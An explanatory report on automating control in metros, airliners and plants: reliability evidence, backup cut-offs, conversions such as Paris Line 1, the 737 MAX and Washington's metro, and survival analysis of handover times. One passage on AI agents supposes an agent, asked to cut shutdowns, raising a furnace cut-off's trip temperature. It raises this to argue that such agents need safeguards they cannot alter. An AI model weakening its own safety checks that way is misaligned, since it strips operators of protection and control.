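Ladkin warns that years of service records can replace tests only if somebody noticed every failure and the new use will have exactly the same mix of inputs as the old one. He describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS and had been written to avoid it. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Service records would not have revealed this dependence, however many years they covered, if the program had never been used during jamming.

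### Butler and Finelli, Littlewood and Strigini

Programmers fix the bugs they find, so a program should become more reliable during testing. In principle, an engineer could measure the trend and predict when the program will be reliable enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. One program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach an aviation-like target after 23 fixes. But the later bugs would show up so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

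Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also showed how little a clean test should change an open mind. If an observer has no prior opinion about a program and sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

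A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Showing that it has an even chance of lasting a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without a failure, unless the observer already had strong reasons to trust the program.

A developer's past successes are only weak evidence that its next system will succeed. If a method has produced $n$ successful systems out of $n$, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of succeeding. After ten successes, that leaves a one in 12 chance that the next system will fall short. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong about the aircraft or the plant.

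These arguments limit what anyone can know about a system before it enters service, but the system may still be reliable. Some complex products have turned out to be extremely dependable, though their makers could confirm it only after long use. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators required extremely low failure rates for airliner software and then, because nobody could prove that the software met them, accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification". This method was good practice in writing, checking and documenting the software.

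Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that people had used arguments like theirs to defend this practice on the grounds that nothing better was possible. They disagreed, because nobody had collected much evidence on how well the recommended practices worked. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone can prove about software, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

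### Meeting targets that tests could not reach

Engineers could calculate the probability that hardware failures would cause an accident, even when they could not test it directly. They measured how often individual parts failed, listed the combinations of failures that would cause an accident and multiplied the probabilities, as in the earlier example of the Trident's three autopilot channels.

Hidden faults complicate the calculation. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a part can break without anyone noticing, and mechanics inspect it every 1,000 hours. The probability that it is already broken is four in 1,000. A catastrophe also requires a second part to fail during a 2.5-hour flight, which has a probability of 2.5 in ten million. The probability of both is one in a billion, but the design still doesn't comply, because the FAA limits the probability of such a hidden fault to one in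 1,000. Inspecting the part every 250 hours would meet that limit. For automatic landing, EASA asks manufacturers in *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) to list any checks their calculations rely on in the flight or maintenance manual.

Airlines also gathered evidence in service. Tridents landed automatically in clear weather, when the pilots could see the runway and take over, and these landings helped to show that the system would work in fog. They were a reasonable test because the autopilot followed radio signals, which fog barely affects. The Trident took seven years to get from its first automatic flare with passengers to its Category IIIA approval, and the system was in service under supervision throughout. Engineers were still improving the equipment, so the demand for proof explains only part of the wait.

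### A weaker target for the main controller

Suppose the owner of a furnace will accept one explosion in 10,000 years. Without a cut-off, the computer that controls the fuel must overheat the furnace no more than once in 10,000 years. Showing this by testing would take 30,000 years of error-free operation.

Now add a cut-off that fails on no more than one in 1,000 demands, which is the SIL 3 limit. If the computer overheats the furnace $c$ times a year and the cut-off fails with probability $p$, the number of explosions a year is

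$$f = c\,p = \frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

The computer is now allowed to overheat the furnace once in ten years, instead of once in 10,000. Ten furnaces could demonstrate this in three years if none of them overheated. The cut-off would have to pass 3,000 tests without a failure, which would take about three weeks at one test every ten minutes. Each result would hold with 95 per cent confidence, so both would hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence.

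British nuclear guidance led designers to the same solution. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that designers could never assume that safety-critical software failed on fewer than one in 10,000 demands. The protection system of the Sizewell B power station could fail on no more than one in 10 million, so software at the permitted limit needed a separate system alongside it that failed on no more than one in 1,000. By 2011 the requirement for the proposed British version of a newer reactor, the EPR, was one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini found this discouraging because methods of proof had not improved to match.

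### When both layers fail together

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the computer and the cut-off fail independently. Suppose they share a temperature sensor, and one in 20 overheatings happens because the sensor reads too low. The computer adds fuel because the furnace seems cold, and the cut-off does nothing for the same reason. If $\beta$ is the share of overheatings whose cause also disables the cut-off, then

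$$f = c\,[\beta + (1-\beta)\,p] = 0.1\times[0.05+0.95\times0.001] \approx 0.0051.$$

That is one explosion in about 200 years instead of one in 10,000. A better cut-off would hardly help, since even a perfect one would get the same wrong temperature. The 3,000 tests would also miss the problem if the technicians ran them with a working sensor.

Separate sensors solve this problem, but one mechanic may still calibrate both wrongly. Identical software can also make a main unit and its backup fail together. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost less than a minute after launch because its main and backup guidance units ran the same program and failed on the same calculation.

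Some engineers proposed having separate teams write different programs for the same task and letting the programs vote. If each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, two should fail together about once in three billion hours. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of a program and ran them on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everybody. Using different versions still improved reliability in such experiments, but by less than it would have with independent failures.

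Testing can't rule out very rare joint failures. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that fail together once in ten million hours. A tester could run them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that they were independent.

### Learned controllers and AI agents

To count failures, an engineer has to know what the system should have done. Butler and Finelli judged whether a program's output was correct by comparing it with a specification. Developers often train a system because they can't write a complete specification for it. Nobody can define a person on a railway track in terms of pixels, so a developer trains a detector on thousands of labelled pictures. Testers can count its mistakes on other pictures, but they can't check its code line by line against a rule. A learned furnace controller is easier to check, because engineers can at least specify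 the highest safe temperature.

The rule of three doesn't depend on how a program works inside, so it applies to learned systems too, but it is hard to match the tests to real use. The Trident's clear-weather landings would have been poor evidence for an autopilot that found the runway with a camera, because fog changes the camera's image. Retraining also creates a partly new system. Littlewood and Strigini argued that a bad software fix could do unlimited damage to reliability, and that only a long run without failures could give confidence in a fix. A developer who retrains a model every month would never have time to complete such a run.

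Simulation can provide much more testing for systems that make decisions infrequently. Butler and Finelli considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A flight computer that makes ten decisions a second would need over a million years of testing. A system that makes one decision an hour would need about 32 years if each test took a tenth of a second, and 1,000 computers could finish in 12 days. Butler and Finelli warned that such systems usually take longer over each decision, and that somebody must also check the answers. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini thought cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the remaining doubts were more about whether the simulation and the checking were correct.

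AI agents are harder to test than controllers with fixed inputs. If an agent carries notes from one task to the next, the tasks are not independent trials. Each new tool also adds situations to test. An agent could also weaken the protection that makes up for the lack of proof. If an operator told it to reduce unnecessary shutdowns, it might raise the temperature at which the cut-off acts. The furnace calculation therefore works for an agent only if the agent cannot change the cut-off, its sensors or its inspection schedule.

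### What regulators accept for AI

Plant engineers do not yet have an established way to approve learned systems. *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, a 2025 position paper from ISA, which writes automation standards, describes machine-learning systems as essentially black boxes with "no well-established assurance regime". The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at any level above SIL 1.

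In January 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. It sorts AI technologies into three classes: those that engineers can assure with existing safety standards, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate method exists yet. It also separates AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI that works outside one, so a plant can use a poorly understood model to optimise control while a conventional system provides the protection. TR 5469 contains guidance rather than requirements, and ISO and IEC have since been working on a fuller specification, TS 22440.

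Aviation can less often back up a learned system with a simple cut-off, so EASA has concentrated on how developers build and check the model. In November 2025 it published its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07. Developers would have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and verify the trained model. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

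## What else slowed the change, sped it up or reversed it?

Demands for proof slowed these handovers, but they don't explain why Paris and London made different choices. Paris took the drivers off a metro line opened in 1900. Around the time of that change, London replaced the Victoria line's trains and signalling but kept its operators. Equipment, labour, money and accidents also affected the dates, and the evidence from timing is strongest for money. Accidents had the most sudden effects, and after one crash in Washington, train operators took back control for more than 15 years.

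### Converting old lines

In January 2003 the Paris transport operator, RATP, began studying whether it could run an existing line without drivers. It chose Line 1. *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* (Churchill, 2012) explains that this was the only line where all the systems involved in automation were at the end of their lives. According to the slides *Automation of Paris' oldest metro line* (Fourtune, Churchill and colleagues, 2012), the signalling dated from 1956, the control centre from 1967 and the automatic train control from 1972. The trains dated only from 1997, so RATP moved them to Line 4 and bought new ones without cabs.

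Engineers converting Paris Métro Line 1 to automatic trains had about three hours a night to work on the track. They strengthened century-old platforms, fitted doors along them and completed some 13,500 jobs before the first automatic trains carried passengers on 3 November 2011. Automatic and manual trains then shared the line. According to Île-de-France Mobilités' *Comité ligne 1* (2012), the line ran only 79 per cent of its scheduled peak service in the first month and 91 per cent by late January. RATP planned to finish the conversion at the end of 2012, ten years after the study for it began.

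ITS International's *Paris metro world first inaugurated today* puts the cost of the conversion at €600 million, only 4 per cent more than the line would have needed anyway. That would put the cost of removing the drivers at about €23 million. This is a low estimate, because it must count nearly all the new trains, signalling and platform doors as purchases RATP would have made anyway. Converting the line ten years earlier would have meant scrapping equipment that still worked.

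Such opportunities are rare. Suppose that trains and signalling each last 40 years, and that a city will convert a line only when both have less than five years left. If their ages are unrelated, the share of lines that qualify at any one time is

$$\left(\frac{5}{40}\right)^2=\frac{1}{64}.$$

Moving the trains to another line, as RATP did, removes one of the two conditions and raises the share to one in eight.

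New equipment was not enough to make London's Victoria line driverless. Its new trains still run through deep, narrow tunnels to platforms without doors. *Driverless Trains on London Underground* (Hawkins, 2020) summarises a leaked business case from Transport for London (TfL), which contrasts these tunnels with Line 1's shallow, two-track tunnels. London's tunnels have no walkways for passengers to escape along. TfL also expected fully automatic trains to stop for longer at stations while platform doors opened and closed and moving steps filled the gaps between train and platform.

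Converting the whole London Underground to driverless trains would have cost more than £7 billion, according to Transport Network's *Driverless London Underground offers 'poor value for money'*. Even after extra revenue and operating savings, Transport for London (TfL) would have been £5.6 billion worse off. TfL thought driverless trains were reasonable value only as part of a wider upgrade of a line. In November 2024 the mayor, Sadiq Khan, said the work should go no further, The Independent reported.

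Madrid is converting Line 6, a 23.5 km loop with 28 stations, to driverless operation. Railway News' *Madrid Metro Line 6 Invests Over EUR 1 Billion Driverless Upgrade* puts the cost at over €1 billion, including €531 million for 48 new trains, and reports that driverless trains are expected in 2027. Madrid closed parts of the line for several months in 2025, according to Urban Transport Magazine's *First driverless metro for Madrid begins trial operations* (2026), whereas Paris had worked mostly at night. In May 2026 the first trains were still on a test track. Railvolution's *On test* (2026) reports that the next step is GoA2, in which drivers stay aboard, so the new trains may enter service before they run unattended.

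A new line avoids most of these difficulties. Paris opened Line 14 without drivers in 1998, 13 years before automatic trains first ran on the older Line 1. As of 2021, London Reconnections' *The Political Myth of the Driverless Tube Train* counted only four conversions among more than 100 metro systems built before 2000.

Yet unattended lines made up only about a sixth of the length that the world's metros added between 2013 and 2023. Old equipment can't explain why most new lines still had drivers. It is also a poor explanation for why some airlines had the equipment to let the autopilot on their Airbus A320s follow collision-avoidance orders but had not switched the function on.

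### Unions and jobs

In July 2020 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called for driverless trains so that London would no longer be "the prisoners of the unions". Ten years earlier, as mayor, he had preferred to spend the money on capacity. London Reconnections replied that station staff, controllers and on-board attendants can strike too. The plan's net cost of £5.6 billion is enough to explain London's decision not to go ahead, even without union opposition. TfL also expected to keep attendants on trains in the deep tunnels, which would have cancelled most of the savings on staff.

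Paris drivers were in a strong position to resist. They earned as much as first-level supervisors and had their own union, according to *Conducteur electrique*, a French study of their work. Fourtune and colleagues report that RATP's managers would not settle on a scheme until they had solved the "social issues". The managers signed a first agreement with the unions in July 2004 and two more in December 2007. The last two came almost four years before the first automatic train and 11 months before engineers installed the line's first platform doors, so bargaining probably didn't delay the opening.

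As automatic trains arrived on Paris Metro Line 1, RATP moved drivers to other lines and added 58 line assistants and operations supervisors. By February 2012, 95 per cent of the drivers still on the line had qualified only recently.

American pilots had a similar dispute over the flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems on large airliners. Their main union wanted three people in the cockpits of the new Boeing 757 and 767. In July 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two were enough. The union accepted this, and the 767 entered service with two pilots in September 1982. Flight engineers kept working for decades on older aircraft designed for a crew of three, so the long life of those aircraft did more to preserve the job than the union's campaign did.

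*Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways* (Cohen, Barron and colleagues, 2015) used data from 23 lines to estimate that running trains unattended could cut staff numbers by 30 to 70 per cent. Wage bills fell by less where the remaining staff earned more. But Community of Metros' *Research* found that some metros put an attendant on every train of a line designed to run without one, for reasons such as customer service. A company can therefore give a machine control and keep the staff, so job protection is a weaker obstacle to closed-loop control than to unattended operation.

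### Who pays, who saves and who is liable

RATP finances, operates and maintains Line 1 until 2039, and repays the extra investment out of lower running costs. Rio Tinto and Texaco also kept the gains from their own projects. All three automated without a law forcing them to. American railways had to pay for positive train control, but most of the safety benefit went to passengers and people living near the track, and the railways installed it nationally only after Congress ordered them to.

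Of two British airlines, BEA lost more flights to fog than BOAC, so it had more to gain from automatic landing. BEA persisted until the system worked in fog, while BOAC's successor gave up. The airlines' designs also differed, so fog alone can't explain the different outcomes.

The expected returns from automating metro lines are uncertain. RATP predicted that Line 1 would repay the added investment in under ten years, while Hawkins gives 15. Cohen and colleagues report that two metros estimated annual returns of 10 to 15 per cent, but that lines built for unattended running cost more upfront. Savings also depend on wages, which may be one reason many cities still build lines with drivers. Most of these figures come from operators that had already chosen automation.

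The effect of liability is harder to trace. When a machine takes over an action, some of the blame for a mistake moves from the operator to the company that designed or maintained the machine. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge over the 737 MAX. Such payments ought to make manufacturers cautious, but changes in liability law do not seem to have determined when any major handover in these industries happened. Companies that ran the whole system, such as Rio Tinto, would have had to pay for many accidents whether a person or a machine was driving.

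Passengers in Kobe and Lille were already boarding unattended trains in 1983, when Bainbridge wrote that the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component. RATP Dev, a company that sells metro operations, says in its 2026 study *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* that passengers now expect driverless trains. The study also quotes an American engineering executive who says that people in the United States can feel insecure without staff aboard. Public opinion may matter more in aviation, but no airline has offered passengers a flight without a pilot, so nobody knows how many would refuse.

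### Accidents that led to new automation

Several crashes led quickly to new requirements. Congress required positive train control about a month after the Chatsworth collision, and TCAS 16 months after the Cerritos collision. After an airliner hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing 92 people, the FAA gave airlines about a year to install ground proximity warnings.

In each case engineers had already developed the technology. The Grand Canyon collision of 1956 caused as much alarm, but nobody had a workable collision-avoidance system for Congress to require. An accident could therefore determine when a nearly ready system became mandatory, but it did much less to speed up the engineering before then. The mandates covered only systems that warned, advised or braked. No government seems to have responded to a crash by requiring machines to drive trains or fly aircraft in normal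 service.

### Washington's metro

Washington's metro opened in 1976 with trains that drove themselves while an operator watched. On 22 June 2009 a Red Line train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. The collision killed nine people and injured 80, according to The GW Hatchet's *Metro expands weekend hours automatic train operation* (2025).

The railway located trains with track circuits, which pass an electrical signal through a section of rail. A train's wheels normally short-circuit the signal, so a missing signal shows that the section is occupied. In the accident covered by NTSB's official report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), train 214 had stopped in a section whose track circuit had faulty electronic modules. The modules were producing a spurious signal that looked like the real one, so the section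 appeared empty and the control system let train 112 approach at speed.

The fault began five days before the crash, after workers replaced a component and raised the transmitter's power, according to *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten*, a forum copy of the investigators' findings. The operator of train 112 applied the emergency brakes, but there was too little time to stop once the stationary train was in full view. The same kind of failure had caused two near-collisions in 2005. IEEE Spectrum's *US Safety Board Determines DC Metro Crash Was Failure of Both Track* reports that Metro staff had come to treat track-circuit alarms as minor.

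The failed equipment belonged to the protection function, which detects trains and limits their speed. The automatic driving equipment had followed the speed commands it received, and investigators did not find it at fault, according to Trains' *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns* (2024). Metro switched off the automatic driving equipment anyway. Operators then drove by hand, with protection that depended on the same kind of track circuit. Some of the remaining circuits still had the defect when the NTSB published its report.

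In September 2014, Metro planned a partial return to automatic driving, with computers driving about six Red Line trains a day outside peak hours, according to METRO Magazine's *D.C. Metro bringing back computer-driven trains 5 years after fatal crash* (2014). By the following April, it was limiting automatic driving to eight-car trains in the rush hour, and the return did not last. Vantuono's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* reports that the lasting return began on the Red Line on 15 December 2024 and reached the final three lines on 15 June 2025. The reversal lasted fifteen and a half years on the first line and sixteen on the last, and operators remain in the cab.

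The restored system often missed its stopping marks. Red Line trains overran stations about 220 times between December 2024 and April 2025, compared with 144 times on the entire network in 2023. In April the local safety commission advised against extending automatic driving. It relented within weeks but attached six conditions to its approval for the last three lines. In August engineers were still lowering approach speeds at one station, according to WMSC's *Arlington Cemetery Train Approach Speed Adjustment* (2025).

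Automatic driving had some advantages too. WMATA's *ATO Update* (2025) reports that no automatic train on the Red Line passed a red signal in about the first six months, while manual trains on other lines did so three times. Those numbers are too small to prove much. Faster running cut the Red Line's end-to-end time from 70 to 66 minutes, and Metro expected to save about $7 million in a year once all its lines ran automatically at full speed.

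Metro took 15 years to restore automatic driving, longer than it needed to fix the track circuits. According to Trains, it put off the return while it dealt with other safety problems. Metro could keep running trains by hand, and the benefit of switching back was a modest $7 million a year. By contrast, a Yokohama line resumed unattended running about three months after an unattended train hit the buffers in 2019. Its operator had a stronger reason to hurry because the line had no regular drivers.

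### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward than on earlier 737s. The new engines tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. To make the aircraft handle like its predecessors, Boeing added an automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down, without the pilots' approval. It could move the tail by 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. Whenever the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS waited five seconds and, if the sensor reading was still high, acted again.

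The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. FAA rules would have forbidden this if Boeing had classed an unwanted activation as catastrophic. Boeing rated it less severe in normal flight because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and follow an existing procedure to stop it. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots kept pulling it back up until they lost control. All 189 people aboard died. The evening before, a different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely.

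The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The next crash came on 10 March 2019, less than five months after the first. The crew of an Ethiopian Airlines flight switched off the motor, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was going too fast for them to move the tail by hand. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

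China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the United States followed on 13 March. The FAA let it fly again on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and shut off if they disagreed. MCAS can now act only once for each steep-angle reading, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training. Regulators thus let MCAS move the tail without pilots' approval again, but with narrower authority.

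The 737 MAX returned to service much sooner than Washington's automatic trains did, although its crashes had killed 346 people. No airline could fly the MAX until Boeing had fixed it, and the grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion.

### The ironies of automation

Boeing's safety case depended on pilots stepping in quickly during a failure they had never practised. Bainbridge had described this problem in process plants 35 years before the Lion Air crash. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the process may control it like a beginner when taking over.

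Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. In manually run plants, some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. People also can't watch closely for rare faults for long. Experiments had found that even motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. The automatic controller can make matters worse by compensating for a developing fault until it no longer can, which leaves the operator with a much bigger problem.

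Automation can work well for years partly because its operators learned their skills on manual plants. The next generation of operators never gets that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them regular practice on a simulator. A simulator can reproduce only the faults its designers have thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems as well as drills for known ones. Aviation has used both manual control and simulator practice. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often in normal service.

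Her design remedies depended on how fast a failure develops and whether the process can stop safely. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. Where a failure leaves only seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if engineers can't make it reliable enough, they should not build the plant. For slower failures, alarms and displays of target values can help an operator catch up. *The ironies of human factors (2025)* objects to the field's wider habit of treating variation in human performance as a fault to remove. It argues that training, procedures and automation work only because people adapt them to circumstances their designers missed.

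Bainbridge's argument can support either slower or faster removal of the operator. An airline may keep pilots flying by hand to preserve their skills. A metro may decide that a bored driver adds little and replace the driver with platform doors and a control room. Operators can also reverse a handover. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual.

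### How well the dates support each cause

| Cause | Direction of effect | Evidence from the dates | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps the savings | Speeds handovers | Texaco, RATP and Rio Tinto acted without a law; US railways waited for one | Fairly strong, but few cases |
| Existing equipment has years of life left | Slows conversions | Paris converted Line 1 when its systems wore out, but London renewed the Victoria line and kept operators | Moderate |
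| Old tunnels and platforms | Slow unattended running | Paris converted a shallow line; London rejected its deep ones on cost | Moderate |
| Union opposition | Slows handovers or changes their terms | Paris reached agreement years before its trains were ready; the flight-engineer dispute ended before the 767 entered service | Weak for long delays, stronger for terms |
| Liability | Probably slows handovers | No major handover clearly waited for a change in the law | Weak |
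| Public reluctance | May slow unattended operation | Metro passengers accepted it in the early 1980s; airlines have not tried it | Weak for metros, unknown for airliners |
| Accidents, when a remedy is ready | Speed up warnings, advice and automatic braking | Laws followed Chatsworth within about a month and Cerritos within 16 months | Strong |
| Accidents involving automation | Reverse handovers | Washington switched off automatic driving; regulators grounded the 737 MAX | Strong for the reversal, weaker for its length |
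| Operators' loss of practice | Either way | No handover date clearly depends on it | Strong for the loss of skill, weak for timing |

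## What base rate does the record yield?

In the cases with usable dates, a task typically took about ten years to get from the first serious project to closed-loop service. The time an operator then stays to watch the machine varies much more. Metros took 18 years to run without staff aboard and an ore railway took about one year, while refineries and airliners still have operators after more than 60 years. Automation also spreads slowly across a whole sector. If growth continues as it did between 2013 and 2023, half of the world's metro length will run unattended by about 2055, but reasonable changes to the data put that date anywhere from 2037 to 2104.

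### The pooled record

The table gives durations in years. A plus sign marks a censored case, in which the event had not happened by the end of the record. A dash means the dates are missing or the clock does not apply.

| Task | Development | Attendance | Diffusion | Site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery unit run by computer | 2–3 (1956–59) | 67+ (since 1959) | – | Weeks, in the maker's plan |
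| Chemical plant under direct digital control | 3–4 (1959–62) | – | – | – |
| Model predictive control | – | – | 26+ (1973–99) | – |
| Real-time optimisation | – | – | 35+ | – |
| Metro trains | 2 (1962–64) | 18 (1964–82) | 41+ (1982–2023) | – |
| Ore trains | 11 (2006–17) | 1 (2017–18) | – | – |
| Main-line passenger trains | – | 8+ (since 2018) | – | – |
| Positive train control | – | – | About 20 (2000–20) | – |
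| Automatic landing of airliners | 19–20 (1945–65) | 61+ (since 1965) | – | – |
| Collision avoidance by autopilot | 28 (1981–2009) | 17+ (since 2009) | 10+ (from 2009) | – |
| Automatic ground avoidance on F-16s | 25–34 (1980s–2014) | – | – | – |
| Emergency landing of light aircraft | 10 (2010–20) | – | – | – |

Some entries depend on which dates are chosen. Metro trains count as supervised from the 1964 service at Hainault and as unattended from 1982, when Kobe's line removed the staff from its trains. Their diffusion period also starts in 1982, because the worldwide counts cover only unattended lines. The 28 years for collision avoidance are counted from the announcement of TCAS, which at first only advised pilots.

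The median development time for the eight tasks that have one is between ten and eleven years. The three shortest were also the first three to finish, so this small record shows no sign that development has sped up. The early tasks may have been easier, because a refinery or a train can stop safely, unlike an aircraft about to land.

The diffusion column has only one finished case, positive train control, and a law forced the railways to complete it. The site column has only one entry, which comes from a computer maker's sales plan. A plant manager testing an advisory system would want the site figure most, but hardly anyone recorded when a particular site stopped carrying out a machine's advice by hand.

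### Counting the unfinished cases

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. They use survival analysis, a branch of statistics that applies to the time before any event, including an operator's departure. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of ten imaginary patients in intensive care. Five die of cardiovascular causes after 80 to 250 days. The other five survive the year, drop out of the study or die of something else. The median for the five cardiovascular deaths alone is 180 days, but it rises to 250 when the calculation also includes the time the other five spent under observation.

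Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier described the method in 1958. Each time an event happens, count the cases still waiting just beforehand, $n_j$, and the number that have the event, $d_j$. The share that gets past that moment is $1-d_j/n_j$. Multiplying these shares together gives the estimated probability that a case is still waiting after time $t$:

$$S(t)=\prod_{t_j\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right).$$

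A censored case counts towards $n_j$ until its record ends, then leaves the calculation without lowering $S$. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) notes that researchers seldom report the mean, because a few very long waits would distort it.

Take four cases from the attendance column: ore trains, metro trains, collision avoidance and automatic landing.

| Years | What happens | Cases waiting beforehand | Share still attended |
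|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ore trains run unattended | 4 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 17 | Record for collision avoidance ends, with pilots still aboard | 3 | 0.75 |
| 18 | Metro trains run unattended | 2 | 0.75 × 1/2 = 0.375 |
| 61 | Record for automatic landing ends, with pilots still aboard | 1 | 0.375 |

The share of tasks that still have an operator first falls to half or less at 18 years, so the median is 18 years. If a forecaster leaves out automatic landing because it still has an operator, the share drops to zero at 18 years, which would mean that every task loses its operator by then. Airliners began landing automatically with passengers in 1965, so that task would have lost its operator by 1983. A forecaster who left out both aviation cases and averaged the remaining two would expect a wait of under ten years.

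Other defensible choices give different answers:

| Change to the four cases | Median wait | Still attended after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 years | 38% |
| Date metros from 1968 to 1981 | 13 years | 50% |
| Count collision avoidance as finished after 19 years | 18 years | 25% |
| Add refineries and main-line trains | Not reached | 56% |
| Leave out automatic landing | 18 years | 0% |

The second row measures the metros' wait from the opening of the Victoria line to the usual date for the first unattended metros. This shortens the wait to 13 years but raises the share still attended after 20 years, which seems backwards. It happens because collision avoidance is still in the count at 13 years, so the metros are one of three remaining cases instead of one of two, and removing them lowers the share by less. An effect like this is a sign that there are too few cases for the method.

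The third row covers a different change. Pilots flew TCAS orders by hand for 19 years before an autopilot could fly them. Pilots stayed aboard afterwards, so the period of human attendance has not ended.

A standard formula, Greenwood's, gives the statistical error. For the four original cases at 18 years it is

$$0.375\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{4\times3}+\frac{1}{2\times1}}\approx0.29.$$

The range within two standard errors of the estimate covers almost all of the span from 0 to 95 per cent. The formula is meant for large samples, so this range is approximate.

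D'Arrigo and colleagues list three assumptions behind the method, and handovers fit none of them well. The first is that a case whose record ends early has the same prospects as those that remain. Collision avoidance leaves the calculation at 17 years, when metros and automatic landing have not yet been handed over, but its prospects resemble only those of automatic landing. The same pilots supervise both tasks and will stop supervising them at the same time, so the two are closer to one case than two.

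The second assumption is that early and late entrants face the same odds, although Rio Tinto started supervised running in 2017 with radio signalling and video links that London Transport lacked in 1964. The third is that exact dates are available, but the start of Rio Tinto's supervised running is dated only to the year.

### How long single lines took

AutoHaul and Kobe suggest that one site needs only about a year of supervised running, even when its sector takes decades to hand over control. AutoHaul was broadly complete by mid-2017, according to Jackson, and its first unattended train ran in July 2018. Kobe kept staff aboard for 18 months.

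Osaka's New Tram took much longer, carrying staff for 10.6 years. Trains on the Victoria line have run automatically with an operator aboard since 1968, and Washington's metro opened the same way in 1976. Across all five lines, the share still attended falls to 0.8 after one year, 0.6 after a year and a half and 0.4 after 10.6 years. The median is 10.6 years, seven times the median of the three lines that stopped carrying staff. Several other London Underground lines have automatic driving and an operator in the cab. Adding two of them would leave more than half of the lines still attended, so there would be no median.

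A year of supervised running also leaves out the preparation. Rio Tinto had worked on AutoHaul for about a decade before that year began. In Paris, RATP took nearly nine years to go from its first study of Line 1 to its first unattended train. One year is a fair estimate for a site that has already installed whatever will replace the operator and has firmly decided to remove the operator, but we can infer little from it about a site that has done neither.

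### When half of all metro length will run unattended

Metros are the only sector here with consistent figures over many years, so they offer the best chance of estimating when a handover will reach half of its sector. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users adopt them. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, trace the use of such curves to a 1957 study of hybrid corn in the American Midwest. The usual formula for the share $p$ at time $t$ is the logistic curve:

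$$p(t)=\frac{K}{1+e^{-(a+bt)}},$$

where $K$ is the final share, $b$ sets the speed and $a$ places the curve in time. If every line eventually runs unattended, $K$ is 1, and the quantity $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ rises by the same amount each year. It equals zero when the share is exactly half.

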